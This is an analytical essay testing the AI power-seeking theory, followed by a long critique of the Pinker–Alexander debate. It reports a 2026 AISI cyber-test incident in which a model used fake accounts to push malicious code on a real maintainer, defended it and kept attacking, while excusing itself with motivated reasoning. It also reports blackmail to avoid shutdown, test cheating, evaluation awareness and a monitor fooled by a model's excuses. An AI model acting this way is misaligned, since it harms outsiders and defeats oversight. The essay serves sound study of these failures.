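| 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed development | The AI Futures Project's November forecast |
| The mid-2040s arrive without AI more capable than any human | The loose date that Bensinger and colleagues give |
| Specialised tools do nearly all the valuable work, with no planning agent among them | Carlsmith's premise about incentives |
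| Developers learn to check a system's goals, and ordinary training keeps producing the intended ones | The premise that training is unreliable |
| AI far more capable than people has real chances to take control for many years, without special safeguards, and never does | The core theory |

The condition about safeguards belongs in the last row because the theory covers only what is likely unless people specifically prevent it. If developers spend heavily on prevention and nothing goes wrong, defenders can say the prevention worked, while critics can say there was nothing to prevent. Only a comparison with less protected systems would help settle this, but nobody should run a superintelligence with fewer protections to make that comparison.

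Some defenders have said in advance what outcomes would test their views. Carlsmith says he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if even one premise turned out to be false. He describes what we would see if the incentives premise failed, in almost the same words as the third row. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario includes many predictions specific enough to grade, but the ones they have put numbers on concern benchmarks, computing power and money. If those predictions failed, they would discredit the scenario's timing without affecting the theory.

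Barnett and colleagues are partly right to call the stories unfalsifiable. They aim the charge at Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book they say offers little evidence for the claim in its title. The conditional claim by Bensinger and colleagues, from the same institute, can fail in principle, since smarter-than-human AI could arrive this decade and cause no catastrophe. But they set no limit on how long the catastrophe might take, so a defender could always say that it has not happened yet. The AI Futures Project has similarly not said how large a slowdown would cancel its forecast. It could do so now, before anyone knows whether the forecast will hold.

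Defenders can answer that the complaint applies to both sides. If the theory and its denial predict the same events until superintelligence exists, today's evidence supports neither. A critic who says powerful AI will be easy to control should also name a result that would change their mind. If either side thinks tests of present systems can produce such a result, it has to say beforehand which behaviour it expects and from what kind of system.

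## What misbehaviour in tests and incidents shows about the theory

There are already many cases of AI models cheating on tests, deceiving people and attacking computers that nobody asked them to attack. A case supports the theory only to the extent that the theory predicts it better than other explanations do. Some believers treat each case as the theory coming true, and some doubters blame each one on a badly designed test.

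### What the rival explanations predict

If instrumental convergence is right, very capable systems will tend to take the same unrequested steps, such as avoiding shutdown, even when their goals are very different. Four other explanations also predict misbehaviour, but they differ on when it should happen and what should stop it.

| Explanation | When a system should misbehave | What should stop it |
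|---|---|---|
| The core theory | When more control would serve its goal, whatever the goal is | Different goals, or restraints it can't get round |
| Imitation of stories | When the situation resembles a story about a hacker or a rogue AI | A different story with the same incentives |
| Flawed training rewards | When similar conduct earned rewards in training | Different training |
| Ambiguous instructions | When it can't tell what the rules allow | A clear rule |
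| Tests built to provoke | When the tester has closed off every acceptable option | An acceptable option |

Flawed rewards are only partly a rival explanation, since the theory itself assumes that training is unreliable. The explanations differ on whether a system seeks power because its training happened to reward that habit or because almost any goal would lead it to do so.

Several explanations predict the same result in the best-known tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown. Instrumental convergence, imitation and provocation explain the blackmail about equally well, since machines that threaten people to stay switched on are familiar from fiction and the researchers had invented the situation. In the team's follow-up experiments, models secretly changed code and helped users commit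 fraud. Helping with fraud is misconduct, but it doesn't give a model more control.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could attack computers. It wasn't trying to provoke misconduct. It asked the models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, deliberately left them connected to the internet, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, and that in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

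In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the routes it was allowed to use and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model defended it and tried again. Nobody accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

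The test was partly to blame. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that a mistake in the instructions had put the intended route off limits, making the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. AISI had accidentally built something close to a provocation. But the model could still have given up or reported that the task seemed impossible, and no instruction told it to attack strangers.

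### What the replays found

Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas", so it might have taken them for characters in the exercise. AISI's researchers weren't yet sure in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The team added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 then continued, but a simulator supplied all the responses, so the model couldn't reach anyone.

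The team also asked the model directly about the situation. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the team added a section to tell it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

These results make the simplest form of the innocent-mistake explanation hard to believe. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it hadn't been told the maintainer was real, telling it should have lowered the attack rate. But the replays don't show that the model knew the truth while it was attacking. It could answer correctly when asked and still reason badly during a task, and it sometimes concluded that the maintainer was simulated despite the clarifications. The replays were in fact simulations, so a model that suspected this was right.

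The clear prohibition stopped most of the attacks, which gives some support to the view that ambiguous instructions caused them. It also counts against the idea of a machine determined to attack at any cost. The three remaining attacks are still worrying, though the team notes that such rules would often come from the user or the system's operator, and the model might have obeyed them more reliably in that case.

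Imitation is harder to rule out. Each replay began with an attack already under way, so the model may have been continuing a familiar pattern. The team therefore also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios that began with a record of failed attempts at the permitted task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of these runs, so the July behaviour is unlikely to have depended on one unusual story. However, all the scenarios were hacking exercises, and a model could have learned from its training text how people behave in those.

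When the team asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted character, though plenty of real programmers use them. In 12% of its answers it even counted the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they say their evidence is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

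### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's analysis, confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". These admissions are fairly credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. Anthropic has more to gain from its suggestion that newer models behave better because of improved training.

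In September, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models accessed real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic had first said that the models seemed to have attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It now said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. In one experiment, researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident to that model without the rest of the task. It was much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system than it had been during the attack. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but did so less well while it had a task to finish.

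Anthropic also searched its training records for the cause and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but didn't become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the rewards didn't directly encourage it. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it. Flawed rewards remain a plausible explanation, but neither AISI nor Anthropic has established that they were the cause.

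These incidents offer limited support for instrumental convergence. In one, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed, though nobody had given it a goal that involved money. But Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, or of attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which fits a little awkwardly with the finding on oversight. The model could have been hiding something, or it could merely have learned to give outsiders reassuring answers.

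The incidents are also evidence about whether people could correct a misbehaving system. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's excuses. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming" AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers reported that their apes combined signs in striking ways. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues, several of whom worked at AISI, see similar faults in the AI research, which they say relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions,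 and describes behaviour in words that assume an intention.

One reply is that an anecdote can show that something is possible. If a model attacks a stranger's software even once, its developer should want to know. Another reply is that words like "wants" and "tries" are often the shortest way to predict what a system will do, and people use them about chess programs without being misled. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains why the model acted as it did, which requires experiments with controls.

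AISI's October study is much stronger evidence than an anecdote because it compares many runs and several models, and varies the information a model receives while keeping the task the same. The team usually writes that the model "stated" something, which avoids assuming that the model believed it. They also warn that they chose the quoted excerpts for clarity. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies much more to news reports, which tend to quote a model's alarming remarks on their own.

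The study has limitations. All 100 scenarios began with a failure, so they don't show how often models attack outsiders when a permitted route is working. An Anthropic model, Opus 5, classified all the behaviour. One result depends on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm a real person, but just three showed a clear gap between answer and action when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real. The phrase "motivated reasoning" comes from human psychology, and although the team thinks the models' motive was probably to complete the task, it admits that this is hard to establish.

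### Whether misbehaviour follows capability or training

Some people expect more capable models to misbehave more, and others expect developers to train the problem away. AISI's 100 scenarios give some evidence for each view. The table lists each company's models roughly in the order they appeared.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
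|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

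OpenAI's rates rose as its models became more capable. Anthropic's rose and then fell sharply, even though its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model misbehaves. If a model holds back only because an attack looks impractical, it may well attack once it finds an easier way, so its reasons for holding back matter too. GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's for that reason.

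Better training may explain the improvement at Anthropic, but the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

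The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The user complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether the model behaves better or worse.

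The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Anthropic built an exercise that models could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. This fall is much less reassuring than the one from 60% to 1% that AISI found, though Anthropic and AISI didn't count exactly the same actions.

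Models also misbehave in less dramatic ways. In July, UK AISI said it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. But a model could cheat constantly without ever trying to gain power.

If better training does explain most of the improvement at Anthropic, critics can say that developers are able to reduce misbehaviour a great deal, and defenders can say that developers don't reliably notice it in time. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks didn't reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5. Defenders may also say that a dangerous system would deliberately behave well in tests, but that can't explain every good result.

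### Anthropic's risk ratings

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", saying the incidents had made it less certain. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, because Mythos 5.1 was still well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers and was speeding up their work no more than current trends would suggest. Outside testing by METR was consistent with this second rating.

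A critic who cites a low rating as good news should also give the reason for the rating. Limited capabilities protect people only until developers build more capable models, whereas evidence that a model had the right goals might also offer some reassurance about its successors. Neither rating shows that present models would seize control if they could, because being less certain that a model is safe is different from finding that it is dangerous.

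### Three different denials

Someone who says these incidents prove nothing may be denying that the behaviour happened, that it shows the system has a goal, or that it would grow into a takeover.

The first denial isn't reasonable for the July incident, because AISI and Anthropic both examined the full records and agree on the main events. People can still object to particular descriptions, such as "escape", which is the wrong word because AISI had given the models internet access.

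Whether the behaviour shows a goal depends on how "goal" is defined. Mythos 5 kept working towards an assigned objective, made plans and changed them when they failed. That meets Carlsmith's definition of agency and counts against the claim that such systems only produce text and pursue nothing. But neither AISI nor Anthropic found a lasting goal of the model's own. Between 43% and 89% of the attacking replays, depending on the model, contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people, which looks more like recklessness than a plot.

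Jerry Kaplan makes the third denial. In his interview with Lehmann, he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. But he takes agents seriously. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and thinks agents are different. His worries include cybersecurity and product liability. The July incident fits his view well, since it was a security failure and nothing in the published analyses suggests resentment. But the theory doesn't require resentment, so as a criticism of the theory his remark is at step 2 of the scale. A better version of his denial would explain why agents that take harmful shortcuts today won't take control when they are far more capable.

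Thorstad's work suggests one such explanation, that a system can be willing to do some harm for the sake of a task without being willing to disempower humanity. Defenders also have a gap to fill. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project to finish an exercise and usually stopped when its notes included an instruction not to. This is far from taking control of everything. Researchers could test part of that gap in a simulation by giving a model a task it can finish within the rules and a chance to gain lasting control that the task doesn't require. The core theory predicts that sufficiently capable models with many different goals would tend to take that chance. If ambiguous instructions or impossible tasks are the real cause of the misbehaviour, the models should not take it.

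## A worked case: Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, 2018 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued against the theory years before any AI agent attacked a stranger's software. His main opponent in 2026 has been Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Readers can now check some of the early claims in their dispute against later events. The dispute is also a good test of the defenders' usual complaint, because several have said that Pinker doesn't understand the argument he rejects.

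### From *Enlightenment Now* to the exchange with Aaronson

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book in praise of science and progress, Pinker was sceptical of AI doom and also objected to the effect of such warnings on the public. *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, by Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, quotes his complaint that few writers on technological risk think about the effects of "the drumbeat of doom". Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked grim and that people should focus on themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show that warnings cause this resignation, because a gloomy person could hold both opinions without having heard any warnings.

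People who worried about AI disagreed about how good Pinker's case was. Torres found a misleading claim or a similar fault in almost every paragraph of Pinker's chapter on existential threats. A reader commenting on *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) thought Pinker's article in *Popular Science* was less rudimentary than what other public intellectuals had written against AI safety.

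Pinker set out his views at length in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in June 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy, for example, is intelligent if the team is trying to win and stupid if it is trying to lose. On this definition there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and Pinker concludes that people will never build an all-purpose superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

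Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson then added fast versions of other great minds, with thousands of copies working together, and argued that people would have little intellectual work left to do. Pinker answered that Einstein's ideas about world politics were poor, so speeding them up would not make them superintelligent. He also argued that speed is little help in searching an enormous space of possible theories, and that faster thinking would not speed up experiments.

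The next month Pinker responded to an objection from the writer Sarah Constantin. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker has defended the use of *g*, so Constantin asked why it could not extend well beyond the human range. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle".

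Some readers thought Pinker had missed the main argument. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, one reader was saddened that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another suggested he might never have read about it. But a third recalled that Stuart Russell had outlined the idea to him on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

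If that memory is right, Pinker had heard the argument two years before the exchange with Aaronson. He didn't mention it in that exchange, so the readers were right about his essays but probably wrong to infer that he had never heard it.

### The letters of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he calls formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and says he would prefer bets on verifiable predictions to an audience vote. He apologises for any inadvertent offence and denies ever calling Alexander names. But he still thinks most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which a paperclip-making AI uses human bodies as raw material.

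Alexander published a reply on 6 October. He promised to address Pinker's four arguments in order and then to impugn Pinker's honour. The first is the 2022 argument about mechanisms, with the added claim that a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In his long answer, published on 23 November, Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which made it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He also makes clear that 2027 was the modal date in *AI 2027*, not the median, which is fairer to its authors than many readers have been. However, the scene he quotes, with biological weapons and drones, is only one way a disaster could happen, so a reader can find its details absurd and still think some disaster fairly likely.

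*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in Rand's voice, scores the debate 2.5 to 1 in Pinker's favor. It also criticizes both men for quarrelling when they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### Pinker's arguments on the scale

The table sorts Pinker's arguments by kind of claim and places them on the engagement scale. His statements about AI progress are a separate matter and come later.

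| Argument | Kind of claim | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a set of mechanisms, not a quantity that can keep growing | Premise | 5 | He answers two replies, the fast Einstein and *g* |
| Discovery has to wait for observation and experiment | Premise | 4 | He explains why faster thinking might not bring a matching gain in power |
| Believers imagine a superintelligence that knows everything | Premise | 2 | The theory needs AI that is far better than people, not omniscient |
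| An intelligent tool won't develop a lust for domination | Premise | 2 | In the theory, control is a means to other goals |
| Scenarios about a single goal such as "cure cancer" are preposterous | Premise | 3 | He doesn't explain why AI with more complicated goals would be safe |
| The real dangers are separate ones, such as unemployment, each with its own remedy | Forecast | None | The theory could be true as well |
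| AI relies on chips and electricity that people supply | Premise | Not scored | Robbins summarises the argument in one line, which is too little to judge |
| Alexander's odds are "moods with decimal points" | Forecast | None | It disputes the numbers and denies no premise |
| Warnings of doom make people give up | None of the four | None | It is about the effects of the theory on the public |

None of these arguments is about a behavioural finding. Pinker compares the dangers of AI to falls, fires and drownings, which people reduce with "policies and patches". If he meant that people could deal with a superintelligence in the same way, his argument about separate dangers would get a score. It would be at step 3, because it leaves out the defenders' point that a fire doesn't work against the people trying to put it out.

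Pinker's scores range from 2 to 5, so a single score would be misleading. He has thought hard about whether intelligence can scale up, but much less, at least in his 2022 writing, about why a capable system might seek control.

### Whether "each model is smarter" answers Pinker

In reply to the argument about mechanisms, Alexander says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He says his argument requires nothing more philosophically dubious than that.

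As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. In the series ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, each number is larger than the one before, but none reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has given a compelling reason for this to happen just below human ability. That is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure it will. But since we don't know where the limit is, it could still be low for some important tasks.

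In 2022, Aaronson gave a better reason for expecting the ceiling to be above human level. Like Carlsmith, he pointed to the human brain's physical limits, and he added that the brain didn't evolve for algebraic number theory.

Alexander also has some evidence that abilities go together. He cites studies that found something like *g* in rats and in comparisons across primate species, and says that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. This evidence extends beyond people, the subject of Constantin's question, but Pinker's comparison with cars can explain much of it. Today's cars have better engines, brakes and radios than those of 1960 because their makers improved many parts. Similarly, newer AI models may do better at many tasks because developers gave them more data and computing power and trained them in several new ways.

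The theory does not require intelligence to be a single thing, which is a problem for Pinker's argument. Suppose an AI is only a bundle of separate mechanisms for science, strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers. If each mechanism is much better at its task than the best person, the bundle meets the theory's first premise, whether or not anyone calls it a superintelligence.

His argument is stronger against people who extrapolate carelessly from one ability to another. An AI that proves theorems may still be poor at planning a war. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models, which suggests that abilities can stay very uneven. Anyone arguing that AI will soon be able to defeat humanity has to show that it will soon have the abilities a takeover would need.

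Pinker's point about experiments also still holds despite Alexander's comparison of models. If half the time in a research project goes on thinking and half on waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. Even if thinking takes nine-tenths of the time, the project is only about ten times faster.

His argument about searching for theories was less successful. He says the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added element doubles the number, a thousandfold increase in speed covers only ten more elements, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the fast Einstein would by definition have Einstein's talent for skipping hopeless theories as well as the extra speed.

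Waiting for results is a serious obstacle in medicine or particle physics, but a much smaller one in mathematics or in attacking computers, where a system can see at once whether an attempt worked. So the argument is a good reason to doubt that a clever AI could quickly invent any weapon it liked, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become dangerous.

### Goals and the lust for domination

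Pinker comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis himself, though one of the LessWrong readers guessed that he hadn't read about it. In his first essay for Aaronson, he makes a claim Bostrom could agree with: a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and somebody or something must build it into a system from outside.

They draw different conclusions from it. Pinker thinks that people who fear AI are extrapolating from human beings, specifically the "alpha-male" kind, and that intelligence alone will not make a tool want to dominate anyone. Defenders of the theory agree that intelligence brings no such urge. They argue instead that control is useful for achieving other goals, which Pinker's remark doesn't address.

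The confusion was still present four days after Pinker's long answer, when he was the guest on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The episode's description includes the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, but a defender of the theory can answer "no" without giving up any part of it.

Pinker could make a stronger argument from another observation in the same essay. Natural selection gave people many goals, including comfort, curiosity, status and the well-being of loved ones, and these goals trade off against each other. An AI that also had many goals might see that control would be useful and still decide that it wasn't worth the setback to its other goals. This objection would apply at step 4 and would be close to Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank.

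But the example of natural selection also helps the other side. Selection favoured people who left descendants, yet few people have that as their main aim in life. They want comfort, status and the other things Pinker lists. A process that selects for one thing can produce creatures that want something else, and defenders fear that training could do the same with AI. If an AI's goal has to come from outside, a lot depends on whether developers can give it the one they intended.

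*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* (Hanania) reproduces another exchange, in which Pinker discussed these questions by email. A reader on Hanania's site objected that Pinker's points were reasons to be unconvinced by the arguments for AI risk, not arguments that there was no risk. The objection is right, but it weakens Pinker's position less than the reader may have thought. If a critic shows that the case for a danger is weak, people should lower their estimate of the risk, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

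### The statements of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Alexander says that at each stage Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. He gives examples from 2019 (around the time of GPT-2), 2022 and 2023. These are forecasts and claims about capability, not premises about what a powerful AI would do.

If Alexander has summed up Pinker's 2019 statement fairly, GPT-3 made it outdated the following year. But his summary calls for some caution, because it is too harsh on Pinker's 2022 statement. The question then was whether each larger GPT model would avoid the blunders that Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had found in the one before. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought the models had no internal picture of the world and that huge amounts of training data could at best make up for the lack. He expected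 "better and better gadgets", so he plainly did expect AI to improve. He also admitted that the models of 2022 had already refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do.

Still, the view he leaned toward was wrong. GPT-4 could count the trophies on a table, and later models did far harder things. Part of his question is still open, because he was asking whether developers could get there by making the same kind of model bigger or would have to add different mechanisms, and they did both. Recent models have had further kinds of training and often use outside tools, such as programs that check proofs, so their success doesn't show whether size alone would have been enough.

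Two other remarks in the same essay have held up less well. Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. Many people now use chatbots for both. He also asked who would care whether the best AI driver was a good babysitter, expecting people to want a separate tool for each job. For language and programming, AI companies instead sold one general model for nearly everything. Specialised systems have done better in other fields, including protein folding, which was on his list.

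In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the AI of the day could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. That is a claim about what the systems of early 2023 could do, and later systems don't make it false. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", which is a forecast, and whether it was right depends on what one measures. Test scores can't grow exponentially for long, since they stop at 100%. But the length of programming task that AI can finish has kept doubling, lately about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate, and by that measure Pinker was wrong.

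Aaronson did better. In 2022 he expected people to know by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, and by 2026 they knew that AI could.

Pinker's failed forecasts are a reason to doubt his predictions about what AI will be able to do in 2030. They also count somewhat against the argument about mechanisms, because he used the lack of a world model to predict that the blunders would continue. They don't count against his argument about goals, because whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate is the same question for GPT-2 as for GPT-6. That argument does have a weakness, but it was already there in 2022, before most of these forecasts had failed.

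In July 2022, Aaronson asked Pinker whether he thought machines able to do everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or thought they might arrive this century and would still be just tools. The first view is a forecast, and progress since then has made it much harder to defend. No improvement in AI's abilities can settle the second, because it is a doubt about the theory.

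### What Alexander's odds rest on

Alexander's figure of between one in five and one in three has to be a personal judgement, because it is for something that has never happened. The survey he cites in his essay on corporate motives would be poor support for it. Over half of the researchers answered 10% or more, but 10% is only half of his lower figure and less than a third of his upper one.

Carlsmith's six premises can show what the odds would require. Suppose the first two, that people can build very capable AI and will want to, are certain, and keep Carlsmith's 95% for the last. The other three are that alignment is difficult, that systems that seek power do serious damage, and that this damage grows into permanent human disempowerment. If each of these has a 60% chance, given the ones before, the overall probability is 0.6³ × 0.95, or about 21%. At 70% each, it is about 33%.

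The whole difference between one in five and one in three thus comes from raising three estimates from 60% to 70%, and no evidence available today could distinguish 60% from 70%. To that extent, Pinker's phrase "moods with decimal points", which Robbins quotes, is fair. Carlsmith said much the same about his own numbers.

But the complaint doesn't justify ignoring the estimate. Even if the first two premises are certain, Carlsmith's figures for the rest give only about 10%. So Alexander must be more pessimistic than Carlsmith about at least one of the other three, and critics can ask him which one and why. He may need to be even more pessimistic, because Carlsmith counts disempowerment that leaves people alive, while Pinker describes Alexander's figure as the chance that AI wipes them out. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should be ready to explain that number in the same way.

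### The attack on Pinker's honour

Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and jokes that he proposed a debate only because California doesn't allow him to propose a duel. On its own, this is at step 1, because it gives readers a reason to think badly of Pinker but no reason to accept or reject any premise. But Alexander also answers Pinker's first argument in the same letter, so the letter as a whole ranks above step 1.

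Something similar had happened to Pinker in 2019, when Torres ended an article in *Salon* by telling readers to comb *Enlightenment Now* for errors that were "perhaps intentionally concealed", according to Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Readers should know about any errors in a book, but an error about AI is just as wrong when the author made it honestly.

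Alexander once gave good advice to people who had lost all respect for Pinker over AI. In a reply included in *Steven Pinker* (Stafforini), a page of quotations, he told them that respect didn't matter, because Pinker was "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments" for them to evaluate. By that standard, Alexander's 2026 attack on Pinker's honour adds nothing to the case for the theory.

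People can check one part of the accusation, unlike the rest. Alexander said on X that Pinker had made or shared claims that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. In his open letter, Pinker says the charge puzzles him. Alexander could settle it by quoting the posts. If the posts contain those claims, Pinker, or the people whose posts he shared, were also at step 1.

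### A bet they could make

Pinker asked for bets on verifiable predictions, and one part of his disagreement with Alexander would suit a bet. According to Robbins, Pinker thinks AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity protects people, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. That disagreement is mostly about what companies and governments will do, and their decisions are often public. They could bet on whether, by the end of 2030, any large power grid or advanced chip factory will run on AI that its staff have no practical way to override.

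If Alexander won, Pinker would have to be less confident that people will remain able to switch AI off. If Pinker won, Alexander could say that 2030 was too early, but he should then commit to a later date. Neither result would show whether an AI in charge of a power grid would use the grid to harm anyone.
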